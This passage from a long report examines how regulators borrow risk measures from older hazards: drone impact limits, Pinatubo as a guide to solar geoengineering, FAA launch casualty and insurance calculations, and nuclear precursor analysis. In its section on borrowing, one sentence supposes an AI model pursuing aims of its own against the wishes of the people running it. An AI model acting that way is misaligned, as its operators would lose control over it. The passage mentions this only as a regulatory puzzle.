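Thirty-three impacts is also a small sample. None caused a serious injury, so by the rule of three, the rate of serious injury is below about 9% with 95% confidence, if one treats the different drones as equivalent. An advisory committee had suggested that a Category 3 drone should have at most a 30% chance of seriously injuring someone it hits, and the tests support that comfortably. For Category 2 the committee had suggested 1%, which would take about 300 impacts without a serious injury to show.

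The FAA's final rule kept 11 and 25 foot-pounds as measures of injury, not as limits on the energy a drone may carry. The FAA read ASSURE's data as showing that a Phantom 3 would need to carry 130 foot-pounds to injure someone's head as badly as a rigid object with 11, and 220 to match a rigid object with 25. Ignoring air resistance, a Phantom 3 gains 11 foot-pounds by falling about 4 feet and 130 by falling about 50, so a limit of 11 foot-pounds on the drone's own energy would have made it useless for flying over people.

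Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, thought even this too strict and recommended a limit of 80 joules instead of 34 joules (25 foot-pounds). The FAA declined, partly because European drones in the relevant class must also meet design requirements that the American categories lack. The 2015 task force had assumed that 80 joules had a 30% chance of killing the person hit, but it was counting all the energy the drone carries, while the European limit applies only to the energy transferred to a person. Anyone who borrows such a number needs to check which kind of energy it measures.

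### Drones and birds

Some members of the 2015 task force wanted to use data on bird strikes instead. Billions of birds fly at the heights that drones use, yet 25 years of FAA data showed that small and medium birds, averaging four pounds, had very rarely caused a fatal aircraft accident. These members urged the FAA to choose a drone weight limit with a similar risk.

This argument depends on how often aircraft hit birds and how much damage each collision does. ASSURE studied the damage using computer models of drones, calibrated with high-speed impact tests. Mississippi State University's *ASSURE Researchers have a Good Week* (2017) reports that drones damage aircraft more than birds of the same size do, because their motors, batteries and some other parts are solid. The researchers concluded that manufacturing standards designed for bird strikes were not appropriate for ensuring that aircraft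 could survive hitting a drone.

A drone is harder than a bird but softer than steel, so comparing it to a bird understates the danger and comparing it to steel debris overstates it.

Bird data also don't help much in predicting how often drones will collide with aircraft. There are far fewer drones than birds, which should mean fewer collisions, but people can fly drones near airports on purpose. In 2017 the FAA was receiving more than 250 reports a month of drones that might endanger aircraft. Nobody could turn that number into a collision rate, because nobody knew how many hours drones flew or how many of the reports were accurate.

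### Volcanoes and particles in the stratosphere

Researchers cannot run a safety test of solar geoengineering on the whole planet, so they rely heavily on evidence from volcanoes. A large eruption puts sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it turns into droplets of sulphuric acid that reflect sunlight. Many geoengineering proposals involve releasing the same gas there from aircraft.

The best-measured case is Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, which erupted in June 1991 and released at least 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. The gas formed droplets that spread around the world, and the average surface temperature fell by about half a degree Celsius over the following year or so. James Hansen's group at NASA had used a climate model to forecast a cooling of about this size before most of it happened. That forecast is better evidence for the model than if someone had adjusted the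 model to fit the data afterwards.

Pinatubo also revealed side effects. The ozone layer became a few percent thinner on average, with larger losses in some regions. Reactions on the droplets' surfaces leave more of the chlorine in the stratosphere in a form that destroys ozone. Much of that chlorine came from the refrigerator and spray-can gases that countries have since phased out. Rainfall over land and river flow also dropped in the year after the eruption.

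These observations establish that particles in the stratosphere can cool the Earth. They are much less reliable for predicting what would happen if aircraft kept adding particles for decades, and some differences between the two cases would make the estimates too high while others would make them too low.

The sulphur gas from Pinatubo entered fairly clean air. A programme that injected sulphur continuously would add it to a layer that already contained droplets, and many of those droplets would grow larger. Large droplets reflect less sunlight per tonne and fall out sooner. Using Pinatubo's figures would therefore overestimate the cooling from each tonne.

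Pinatubo's eruption cooled the planet by about half a degree in 1992, but its effects faded before the oceans had time to respond fully. At its peak, the layer of droplets reduced the energy reaching the Earth by about 3 watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts and would eventually warm the planet by around 3°C. By the same ratio, a layer that stayed as thick as Pinatubo's would eventually cool it by a little over 2°C, more than four times the cooling in 1992. Anyone who used the 1992 figure to set the thickness of a permanent layer would make it far too thick.

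Estimating the ozone loss from a given layer using Pinatubo probably gives too high a figure, because the amount of chlorine in the stratosphere has been falling since the late 1990s. But the layer would be there every year, so the ozone could not recover as it does between eruptions.

Pinatubo is least useful for predicting what would happen if a long solar geoengineering programme suddenly stopped. The eruption also stopped suddenly, and temperatures returned to normal within a few years after 1992, but its droplets had offset the warming from only a couple of years' growth in greenhouse gases. A programme that had run for several decades might be offsetting a degree or more of warming, and in climate models most of that warming returns within a decade or two of stopping. Ecosystems and farmers would have to cope with faster warming than any eruption in the era of modern measurements has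 produced.

Pinatubo was also only one eruption, so its effects are hard to separate from other changes in the climate. An El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, hid some of the cooling in 1991 and 1992. Pinatubo's effect on any one country's rainfall is even harder to separate from ordinary weather. Two large eruptions in 1809 and 1815 together produced a cold decade, which is somewhat more like a sustained programme, but few people were measuring temperature then and nobody was measuring ozone.

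### Does borrowing regulate the old technology?

A common objection is that borrowed measures protect people from the previous technology. *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), an article from AEI, an American think tank that is often sceptical of regulation, cites early laws that required a man with a red flag to walk in front of every car. It argues that regulators applied a remedy for runaway horses because that was the hazard they knew. The laws removed the car's main advantage, its speed, and pedestrians did not learn how to behave around fast traffic. The article suggests that regulators of AI may be making the same mistake.

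The drone industry made a similar complaint about the FAA's limits. Several commenters on the proposal said that no small drone behaves like rocket shrapnel, and one trade association called the use of the debris standards "fundamentally flawed". The FAA agreed that drones do not behave like debris, but replied that its rule limited injury and let manufacturers use any sound method to show that they met the limit. It later accepted test methods from Virginia Tech (in 2024) and, as Unmanned Airspace's *FAA outlines acceptable means of compliance for small drones flying over people* reported, from the company AVSS.

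This reply is largely convincing. The FAA borrowed a judgement about how severe an injury to a bystander is acceptable, which does not depend much on what hits them, and relied on drone tests to determine how hard a drone hits. The 250-gram limit is easier to criticize, because it fixes a feature of the machine and gives manufacturers no credit for making a heavier drone softer. The red flag rule had the same fault. Regulators in the 1890s had no reason to assume that a car would bolt like a horse, but they could reasonably have borrowed the fact that faster vehicles injure pedestrians more severely, and set a speed limit.

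The FAA replied that its rule allowed no injury worse than those possible under its space-launch regulations, but it did not address how much more often drones fly than rockets. Because of that difference, the same limit on each injury could allow many more injuries in total. The drone categories also lack the launch regulations' cap on the combined risk to the public from each launch. In this respect the borrowed limit may be too lenient, although the industry complained that it was too strict.

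The objection is strongest where no known hazard does harm in the same way. When criminals use an AI model to write fraudulent emails, regulators can start from what they know about fraud and then ask how much the model increases its volume or success. If a model pursued aims of its own against the wishes of the people running it, regulators would have no record of harm from a comparable older machine. The method would fail at its second step, and a regulator who continued anyway would be choosing an estimate because it was familiar.

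## Calculating risk before the first launch

When no known hazard is similar enough to use as a guide, a regulator can calculate the risk from its parts. American missile ranges used this method first, and the government now requires it for commercial launches.

### From missile ranges to licences

In 1949 Congress authorized the missile range that became the Cape Canaveral range. *FAA Proposed Consequence Protection Criteria for Flight Safety Systems and Flight Abort* (Wilde, 2019) cites a letter in which the Secretary of Defense promised that missile tests there would be "no more dangerous than conventional airplanes flying overhead". The range's priority was to keep debris away from people. Its officers tracked each missile and destroyed any that strayed, which protected the public even if the missile was unreliable.

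A rocket going to orbit has so much energy that debris could reach a populated area at some point in the flight. The ranges can rarely keep all debris away from people, so they also had to calculate the remaining risk.

In 1984 the Commercial Space Launch Act gave the Department of Transportation the job of licensing private launches. Its new licensing office issued its first final rules in April 1988, before any licensed launch had taken place, and judged each application individually. The office could be flexible, even though the commercial industry was starting with no record, because every commercial launch at the time used a federal range. The range made the final decision on whether a rocket flew, and its staff had decades of practice in protecting the public. The office moved into the FAA in 1995. The FAA first set a fixed limit on risk in 1999, after about a hundred licensed launches,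 in its *Commercial Space Transportation Licensing Regulations*.

### Expected casualties

The limit applies to expected casualties, the average number of people seriously hurt or killed per launch, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. It covers the public on the ground and at sea, but not anyone on board. The calculation has five steps.

1. List the ways the rocket could fail. The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) describes eleven common ones, including loss of thrust, a steering failure, a burst tank and a stage that does not separate.
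2. Give each failure a probability in each phase of the flight.
3. Work out where the debris would fall, given the rocket's speed and height, the wind and the way it breaks up.
4. Multiply the area in which debris would seriously hurt someone by the number of people per unit of area, allowing for the shelter that buildings provide.
5. Add up the results for every failure and every place.

In its simplest form, the sum is

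expected casualties = Σ (probability of failure × harmful debris area × population density)

Suppose a rocket has a 1% chance of failing over land, its debris would harm anyone within a total area of 1,000 square metres (0.001 square kilometres), and 50 people live on each square kilometre below:

0.01 × 0.001 × 50 = 0.0005

That is 5 expected casualties in 10,000 launches, five times today's limit of 1 in 10,000. If the operator moves the flight path to land with 10 people per square kilometre, the risk falls to 1 in 10,000, which just meets the limit. Cutting the chance of failure to 0.2% would have the same effect, but the operator of a new rocket could not show that it had done so, whereas a change of flight path is much easier to verify.

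Expected casualties are an average, not a probability. A figure of 5 in 10,000 could mean that five launches in 10,000 each hurt one person, or that one launch in 100,000 hurts fifty.

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 provides a partial check on this kind of calculation. The shuttle broke up over Texas, and searchers recovered about 90,000 pieces weighing around a pound each, but nobody on the ground was hurt. The accident investigators' analysis, which Wilde describes, put the chance of at least one casualty on the ground at only about one in five, because the debris fell on an area with about 85 people per square mile. If the shuttle had come down one orbit later and scattered the same debris over Houston, the chance would have been between 89% and 98%. The lack of injuries fits the one-in-five estimate, but one accident cannot confirm the model.

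The total can also leave out risks. When the FAA separated its limits for launch and reentry, the risk-analysis company ACTA pointed out that a spacecraft might break down in orbit and fall back later, out of control. The FAA agreed that its figures did not include this risk, and replied in *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) that the law lets it license only deliberate reentries.

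### How likely is a new rocket to fail?

Failure probability is usually the least certain number in the calculation. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely report that new rockets have failed significantly more often on early flights than predicted by assessments based on the reliability of valves, pumps and software. Those assessments typically describe a mature rocket, after testing and early flights have exposed many of its faults.

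The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) estimates a new rocket's chance of failure from the records of earlier new rockets. It reports that between 1980 and 2002, developers who had never launched successfully failed in 8 of 11 attempts worldwide, while new rockets from experienced developers failed in 5 of 18. For a rocket's first two flights, the guide uses the upper end of a 60% confidence interval around the failure rate for that type of developer. This gives about 86% for a newcomer and 40% for an experienced developer, although the FAA may adjust the figure.

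This method also borrows from an analog hazard, and it raises the same question of how similar the old cases are. The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, draft guidance released for comment in August 2025, tells operators to compare rockets' designs, their developers' experience and how thoroughly the developers test before flying. Testing matters because companies that expect to learn from early crashes have more of them. Operators may still use component-by-component estimates if the results agree with flight history.

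After two flights, the rocket's own record takes over. Suppose both succeeded. The guide finds the failure probability at which a rocket would get through two flights 20% of the time:

(1 − p)² = 0.2, so p ≈ 0.55

It then takes the midpoint between that figure and zero, which is 0.28. The guide also accepts a Bayesian estimate that starts with one imaginary failure in two imaginary flights and adds the real flights and failures. The last column below gives the 95% upper bound, which for records with no failures comes from the equation behind the rule of three.

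| Record so far | FAA reference value | Bayesian estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 flights, no failures | 28% | 25% | 78% |
| 2 flights, 1 failure | 50% | 50% | 97% |
| 8 flights, no failures | 9% | 10% | 31% |
| 8 flights, 2 failures | 28% | 30% | 60% |

The two estimates agree closely, but both are far below the upper bounds. After two clean flights, 28% is a reasonable best guess, but the rocket could easily be twice as likely to fail. Expected casualties are proportional to the failure probability, so they could also be twice as high.

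In 2000 the FAA had proposed a simpler method, which assumed a 31% chance of failure for each of a rocket's first 15 flights and 10% for each of the next 15. The 2005 guide calls that method rigid. The same percentages would have applied whether a rocket's early flights succeeded or failed.

Even a long flight record can leave the risk of failure uncertain. The Delta II had failed 9 times in 227 launches before it carried NASA's GRAIL mission to the Moon, and valid methods still put the chance of failure on its next launch anywhere from under 2% to over 4%, depending on how much the rocket was assumed to have improved. Major redesigns also make earlier flights less informative. The draft guidance treats successive versions of SpaceX's Falcon 9 as different enough that flights of the older version may count for less.

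The operator must then divide the total among the phases of flight. In the draft guidance's example, an operator estimates from the data that failures are split evenly between the first and second stages, give or take ten percentage points. Launches from Vandenberg in California endanger more people during the first stage, so the operator should assign 60% of the failures to that stage. For launches from Cape Canaveral, where the second stage endangers more people, the operator should assign 60% to the second stage. The guidance allows this adjustment because an operator who is unsure of a value should choose the one that gives the higher estimate of risk.

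### Aborting the flight

If the failure probability could be 28% or 56%, it makes sense to concentrate on limiting the harm a failure can do. A flight safety system does this by ending the flight before the rocket can reach people. Ground stations and onboard instruments track the rocket, and a computer or an officer compares its path with limits drawn on a map. If the rocket crosses a limit, the system shuts down the engines or sets off explosive charges. Breaking up the rocket high in the air disperses its propellant, which would otherwise explode on impact and hurt people over a much larger area.

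Suppose a new rocket has a 28% chance of failing near its launch site, and a failure without an abort would cause an average of 0.1 casualties. The expected casualties are 280 per 10,000 launches, far over the limit of 1 per 10,000. An abort system that fails once in 1,000 times would reduce the figure to 0.28, ignoring debris from the abort itself. Even if the rocket's true chance of failure were 56%, the figure would be 0.56, which is still within the limit. Without the abort system, the operator would have to show that the rocket failed no more than once in 1,000 flights. By the rule of three, that would take about 3,000 flights without a failure.

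The abort system needs the same reliability, but engineers can test its receivers, batteries and charges on the ground. As Wilde explains, the FAA proposed in 2019 that the most dangerous launches have an abort system that works 99.9% of the time, with 95% confidence. The multiplication above also assumes that the rocket and its abort system fail independently. A navigation fault could both send the rocket off course and prevent the abort system from detecting the error, so the rules in force at the time required at least one tracking source independent of the rocket's guidance.

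Ending a flight early does not always reduce the risk to people on the ground. A rocket launched from Cape Canaveral to the International Space Station typically passes over parts of Europe just before reaching orbit. If it broke up there, by accident or on command, debris could land on populated areas. The risk is often low because debris could hit people only if the rocket failed within a window of a few seconds, and the heavy lower stages have already fallen into the sea by then. SpaceX reduced the risk further for its Dragon capsule by building a weak spot into the heat protection, so that after a launch failure the capsule would break up on the way down instead of hitting the ground with full propellant tanks.

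### A limit that assumes the rocket fails

The FAA has a second limit that does not depend on the failure probability. It applies to conditional expected casualties, the average number of people who would be hurt if a particular failure happened:

conditional expected casualties = expected casualties ÷ probability of the failure

In the worked example, 5 in 10,000 divided by 1% gives 0.05. At 10 people per square kilometre, the figure is 0.01. The eCFR's *Safety criteria*, the online text of the current American launch rules (Part 450), sets the limit at 0.001 for land the operator does not control. The figure for the launch that passed the first test is therefore ten times the second limit. With the same debris area, the launch would meet that limit only over land with at most one person per square kilometre.

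The operator has two other ways to comply. It can use an abort system, which must meet stricter standards if any reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 casualties on average. Or it can show that the vehicle is reliable enough in that phase of flight. An airliner that carries a small rocket to its launch height would probably qualify as reliable enough, because it has the flight history that a new rocket lacks.

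The FAA recommends doing this calculation separately for each kind of failure in each second of flight, using at least 300 simulated failures each time. Averaging over a longer period could hide the risk during a few seconds when the rocket points at a town. The limit also restricts rare disasters that the main calculation might allow. A rocket with a one-in-a-million chance of hurting fifty people adds only 0.00005 to expected casualties, but few people would accept fifty casualties from one failure.

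An earlier FAA rule from 2000 was stricter with new vehicles. It required anyone flying an "unproven" reusable vehicle to assume that it would certainly fail, and still keep expected casualties to 1 in 10,000 at every point in the flight. The FAA reasoned that because nobody knew such a vehicle's failure rate, controlling the consequences of a failure was the most effective protection. Part 450 is more permissive about consequences, but it applies to rockets of every kind.

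Wilde justifies the 0.01 threshold by comparing it with the risks from stored explosives and aircraft. Safety distances around explosives allow at most one dangerous fragment per 600 square feet. A person takes up about 6 square feet, which gives a 1% chance of death. When a private or other general aviation aircraft crashes and someone on board dies, the crash causes an average of 0.03 casualties on the ground. The explosives figure is a weak precedent because it limits the risk to each person, while the rocket threshold limits the total risk to everyone. The aircraft figure is a better match, but aircraft fail far less often than rockets, so the comparison is reassuring only if the launch also meets the limit on expected casualties.

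### From 30 in a million to 1 in 10,000

The acceptable risk level has changed since 1999, partly through the choice of which hazards to add together.

| Rule | Expected casualties allowed per launch |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 30 in a million from debris |
| 2006 | 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and distant blast |
| 2016 | 100 in a million from all three combined |
| 2020 (Part 450) | The same, plus protection against severe harm if the rocket fails |

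The FAA took the first limit from the Air Force, which had published it in 1995 because it best represented the risk of past launches. Nobody had been hurt, so the FAA saw no reason to require anything different from what the ranges were already doing.

In 2010, after more than 5,000 launches, the Air Force decided that a combined limit of 100 in a million would not harm public safety. NASA adopted the same limit that year, and the FAA followed in 2016. The new limit is only slightly higher than the sum of the three separate limits of 30 in a million that it replaced. But a rocket whose risk came almost entirely from debris could now pose more than three times the risk previously allowed.

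The 5,000 launches are weaker evidence than they sound. By the rule of three, that many launches without a casualty would show only that fewer than about 6 launches in 10,000 hurt anyone, while the new limit is 1 expected casualty per 10,000 launches. On average, 5,000 launches would cause 0.15 casualties at the old limit and 0.5 at the new one, so a clean record is likely under either. The FAA denied relying on the record of past launches. It argued that the law lets it regulate only as far as public safety requires, and that it had no grounds to be stricter with private companies than the Air Force and NASA were with themselves.

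The 2016 rule also rounds to one significant figure, so a launch with a calculated risk of 149 in a million passes. ACTA objected that this raised the limit to 50% above Air Force and NASA practice. The FAA replied that the estimates were too uncertain for the difference to be meaningful, and cited two equally valid failure estimates for a Falcon 9 that differed by about 40% for part of the flight. The FAA was right about the uncertainty, but uncertainty is at least as good a reason to round down. ACTA had suggested a limit of 9 in 100,000, which after rounding would have allowed launches only up to 95 in a million.

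Blue Origin, a rocket company, wanted a limit of 1 in 1,000 because federal ranges had sometimes granted waivers for risks that high. A waiver lets one operator depart from a rule after showing that the operation is safe by other means. The FAA rejected the 1 in 1,000 limit, saying that a normal limit should be lower than the risk a regulator might accept in unusual circumstances. This seems right, since each waiver gets individual scrutiny that a launch under a general rule may not get.

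Part 450 also limits the risk to each individual, because an average could hide a high risk to a few people. No member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty in a launch. Keese and Barton, in *Risk Assessment and Its Application to Flight Safety Analysis*, describe this figure as the long-standing maximum for bystanders in weapons testing at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

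### Which everyday risks should count?

None of these calculations shows how much risk is acceptable. In 1999 the FAA said that launches should not expose the public to more than normal background risk, which it defined as the risks people accept voluntarily in daily life. Wilde writes that the FAA's limits are less than 1% of the annual risk to American pedestrians.

The American engineer Chauncey Starr had made the general case for such comparisons in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He argued that societies find a rough balance between the risks and benefits of technologies by trial and error, so accident statistics show what risks people will accept. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with estimated benefits for activities such as driving, flying and hunting. He concluded that, for a similar benefit, people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they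 choose than from those imposed on them.

The main objection is that people may put up with a risk without finding it acceptable. They may not know about the danger or have an affordable way to avoid it, and the benefits may go to somebody else. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly about thirty activities and technologies, and the respondents thought many of these should be safer. A regulator therefore cannot decide what to allow from past accident rates alone, but can use them to check whether a proposed limit is far out of line with existing risks.

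Starr's own finding counts against the FAA's choice of benchmark, because people living under a flight path have not chosen the risk. Space Access, a company planning reusable rockets, told the FAA to compare launches with involuntary risks instead, and proposed a limit of 1 in 10 million for each person. The FAA defended its benchmark, but also replied that its limit would compare well with involuntary risks once divided among the people exposed. If 100,000 people shared a risk of 30 in a million equally, each would face 3 chances in 10 billion. Space Access was right about the principle, but the FAA's limit was stricter for most people than the one the company proposed, although people close to the launch site could face much more than the average risk.

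The aircraft comparison has a similar problem, because its result depends on whether deaths are counted per flight or in total. Between 1984 and 2013, American airliners killed about 0.26 people on the ground per million departures. The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2020) lists a guideline of 30 expected deaths per million missions, more than 100 times the airliner rate. At that level, total expected deaths from launches stay small only because launches are rare.

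The Council also has an annual limit of 0.003 expected casualties, which 30 launches at the per-launch limit would reach. Part 450 limits the risk of each launch but not the yearly total, so a company can comply on every launch and still expose the public to ten times the risk by flying the same rocket on the same path ten times as often.

### Insurance without any claims

The government also requires launch companies to insure against harm to the public and damage to government property, or to show that they could pay in some other way. Car insurers can use millions of past claims to work out how much cover drivers need. No American space launch had caused a public casualty by 2019, according to Wilde, so the FAA has to calculate the amount of launch insurance from the same kind of model that it uses for safety.

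The FAA calculates the maximum probable loss, the largest loss that is reasonably likely to result from the launch. Under its rules, a loss is reasonably likely if the chance of it happening is at least 1 in 10 million for harm to the public, or at least 1 in 100,000 for damage to government property.

Suppose the model gives these results for one launch.

| Casualties | Chance of at least this many |
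|---|---|
| 1 | 5 in 100,000 |
| 5 | 2 in a million |
| 22 | 1 in 10 million |
| 100 | 5 in a billion |

The largest accident above the cut-off has 22 casualties. At an assumed $3 million each, the company would need $66 million of cover for injuries, plus an allowance for damaged property. If the chances between these rows follow the same curve, about 8 casualties would be expected per 100,000 launches, at an average cost of about $250 per launch. The cover is much larger than this average because it must pay for a bad accident, whereas the average is small mainly because most launches hurt nobody.

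An error in the failure probability affects the required insurance cover less than it affects expected casualties. If the rocket is twice as likely to fail as estimated, expected casualties double, but the largest accident with a probability above the cut-off grows only from 22 casualties to 31, so the cover rises by about 40%. Nobody can confirm from experience that larger accidents are less likely than the cut-off, because that would take 30 million launches without one.

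The law caps the insurance a company must carry for claims by the public at $500 million, or less if insurers do not offer that much at a reasonable price. If claims exceed the required insurance, the government may pay up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 prices. The company is responsible for anything beyond that. The FAA objects to calling this arrangement "indemnification" because the government pays only if Congress votes the money. At the end of 1999, Congress extended the arrangement's expiry date by a year, according to the FAA's *Financial Responsibility Requirements for Licensed Reentry Activities* (2000).

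The maximum probable loss determines how the company and taxpayers would share the costs of an unlikely disaster. If the model underestimates the damage from a rare accident, the company buys too little insurance and taxpayers may have to cover more of the loss. The company has little financial reason to point out such a mistake, so the FAA has to find it.

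## Reporting near misses and other warning signs

Once people start using a technology, small failures can show, before anyone gets hurt, whether the risk calculation behind its approval was right. These failures are much more common than accidents, so a record of them builds up sooner. American nuclear regulators have been quantifying the risk from such failures, called precursors, since 1979. Their method needs only a description of what happened and some knowledge of what else could have gone wrong.

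### From an event to a probability

1. Reconstruct the event, including what broke, for how long, and what the operators did.
2. List the safeguards that still stood between the event and an accident.
3. Estimate the chance that all of those would have failed too.

Suppose a nuclear plant has two diesel generators to run its cooling pumps if the electricity grid fails, and engineers discover that one of them could not have started at any time in the past 96 days. The grid stayed up, so nothing happened. Assume that the grid fails once in 25 years, that the second generator fails one time in 20, and that the plant's remaining means of cooling the reactor fail one time in 100:

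(96/365) × 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 5.3 × 10⁻⁶

With both generators working, the risk over those 96 days would have been one-twentieth as high, so the fault added about 5 in a million to the chance of a damaged reactor core. If the engineers had found the fault within four hours, it would have added less than 1 in 100 million.

If the grid had failed while the generator was broken, the first two factors would have dropped out of the calculation. The chance of core damage would have been 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

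### The Accident Sequence Precursor programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires operators of every American power reactor to report complicated shutdowns, failures of safety systems and certain other events. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), contractors screen out about 85% of the reports, and analysts examine the rest, using a computer model of the plant when needed. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives the cut-offs.

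| Chance of core damage | NRC's term |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in a million | Precursor |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor |

For a hidden fault, like the broken generator, the figure is the risk that the fault added. For an event that disturbed the plant, like a grid failure, it is the chance that the event would have led to core damage.

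The NRC aims to have no significant precursors in any year (Reyes, 2005, *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*). It missed that goal in 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio turned out to have a badly degraded reactor vessel lid, debris that could have blocked its emergency cooling, and a design fault in its high-pressure pumps. Analysts put the combined risk from these problems at 6 in 1,000.

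In *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, Hunter (2025) counts 165 reports from operators. Of these, 24 needed analysis and nine described precursors. An inspection found a tenth precursor that no operator had reported. Six of the ten precursors involved emergency diesel generators or their equipment.

The NRC's count of precursors leaves out some events that were riskier than ones it includes. In March 2024 a transformer fire shut down the Waterford plant in Louisiana, with a 6 in a million chance of core damage, and the NRC did not class it as a precursor. In July it did class a grid failure at the South Texas plant as a precursor, though the chance of core damage was only 4 in a million. For events that disturb a plant, the NRC raises the cut-off to match the risk of one particular kind of shutdown at that plant, which is 18 in a million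 at Waterford. The adjustment keeps uncomplicated shutdowns out of the data, but it makes precursor counts unreliable for comparing plants.

A count of precursors also doesn't show how much they differ in risk. There were 74 from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the programme's history, but two of them, both grid failures, accounted for about 65% of the combined risk. The lack of any significant upward trend, which Hunter takes as a sign that oversight is working, is weak evidence, because with about seven precursors a year, chance alone would produce ten or more in roughly one year out of five. Generator failures accounted for 16 precursors in the latest three years, equalling the record, and even that did not produce a significant trend over the decade.

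### Adding precursors together

If ten events each had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming an accident, the expected number of accidents is 0.1. Dividing that number by the exposure gives an estimated accident rate, even if no accident has happened.

Minarick and Kukielka were the first to estimate how likely reported events at American reactors were to lead to severe core damage, in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982). They went through about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 closely, and identified 169 precursors. Of these, 52 had at least about a 1 in 1,000 chance of severe core damage. The 52 included the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a probability of 1 because it did damage the core.

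The table below adds up the 52, using scores listed by Minogue (1983), in *Interim Research Information Letter 136 for the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*. (The scores appear to be logarithms, and reading them that way reproduces the study's published result.)

| Event | Chance of severe core damage |
|---|---|
| Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | 1.00 |
| Browns Ferry cable fire, 1975 | 0.40 |
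| Rancho Seco instrument failure, 1978 | 0.25 |
| The other 49 events combined | 0.30 |
| Total | 1.95 |

American reactors had run for roughly 430 reactor-years in this period:

1.95 / 430 ≈ 0.0045

That is 4.5 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, the top of the range of 1.7 to 4.5 that Minarick and Kukielka published. The Reactor Safety Study, a large government risk calculation from 1975, had put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 0.05 per 1,000. The new estimate was 34 to 90 times higher. The two studies counted slightly different things, since a core can suffer severe damage without melting, but that hardly explains so large a gap. At the 1975 rate, the chance of even one accident by the end of 1979 would have been only about 2%.

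The precursors that came before the Three Mile Island accident add up to about 0.9 expected accidents, compared with about 0.02 at the 1975 rate. The comparison is a little unfair, because the analysts chose their probabilities after the accident and drew some of them from later data. But most of the 0.9 comes from two events that anybody could have studied at the time: the Browns Ferry fire and the Rancho Seco failure, in which a light bulb knocked out much of the plant's instrumentation.

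The nuclear industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, disputed the result, concluding in September 1982 that the estimate was thirty times too high. According to Minogue, who ran the NRC's research office, its reviewers extended the exposure into 1982 without including any precursors from the added years. That was a mistake, because it would make any technology look safer. They also adjusted for improvements made since Three Mile Island, which is reasonable for predicting future accidents, but the study had estimated the risk from 1969 to 1979.

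Their stronger objections were that the study had used generic diagrams of safety systems instead of each plant's actual equipment, and had given operators too little credit for improvising. To allow for repairs, the analysts had weighted each failure by 0.1, 0.5 or 1, depending on how easily they thought someone could have fixed it in time. Changing a weight from 0.5 to 0.1 makes that failure count for a fifth as much.

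After the reviews, the contractors lowered their range to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. By then, calculations for individual plants averaged about 0.3, six times the 1975 figure, so the two sets of estimates were closer together. Minogue argued that the remaining difference was within the uncertainty if the three largest events were left out, since new requirements should prevent them from happening again. Purple (1982), in *Board Notification*, had similarly told licensing boards that required changes should remove about 85% of the risk, the same share that those three events account for in the table.

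Excluding those events still gives a rate of about 0.7 per 1,000, fourteen times the 1975 estimate. Excluding them also assumes that the fixes worked completely and that no new kind of event would replace the old ones. Every large event looks like a special case once engineers have understood it, so a regulator who removes each one from the data will always conclude that the risk is low.

Both sides trusted the ranking more than the rate. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, who worked for the same company as Minarick and Kukielka, found the ranking reasonable in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (1983) but considered the overall rate only a rough indicator of past performance. Minogue agreed, because each further step from the observed failure towards the accident relies more on extrapolation. Minarick and Kukielka's failure rate for backup feedwater systems, for example, came from eight events,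 so the true rate could easily have been half as high or nearly twice as high. An estimate this rough can reveal a fiftyfold error in an earlier calculation, but not a twofold one.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, six weeks after the reactor at Davis-Besse first started up, a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The instrument that operators relied on showed a rising water level, because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water up into the tank where the instrument measured it. Thinking the system was too full, the operators shut off the emergency pumps that were refilling it. After about twenty minutes, someone realized what was happening and closed a second valve. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the core was unharmed.

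In February 1978 an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, warned colleagues in a memo that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He asked the company to tell operators not to shut off the pumps too soon. Thirteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same company. The operators made the same mistake, but this time the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island later found that the company had not passed on the instruction before the accident.

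The plant had reported the 1977 event. In September 1978 a review committee advised the NRC to analyse precursors systematically, but the work did not begin until June 1979, after the accident.

Earlier analysis might not have been enough. The 1982 study gave the Davis-Besse event about a 1 in 800 chance of core damage, which put it among the lowest fourteen of the 52. It ranked close to another stuck-open relief valve, at Three Mile Island itself on 29 March 1978, almost exactly a year before the accident. Minogue acknowledged that risk models of the time dealt poorly with operators making things worse by doing something wrong. An engineer who read the account could see the danger more clearly than an analyst who looked only at the event's score. A reporting system therefore has to give the full account to people who run similar machines, as well as a number to the regulator.

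### Confidential and compulsory reports

American aviation had learned the same lesson a few years before. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, because its crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same error and narrowly missed the ground. They told their company, which warned only its own pilots.

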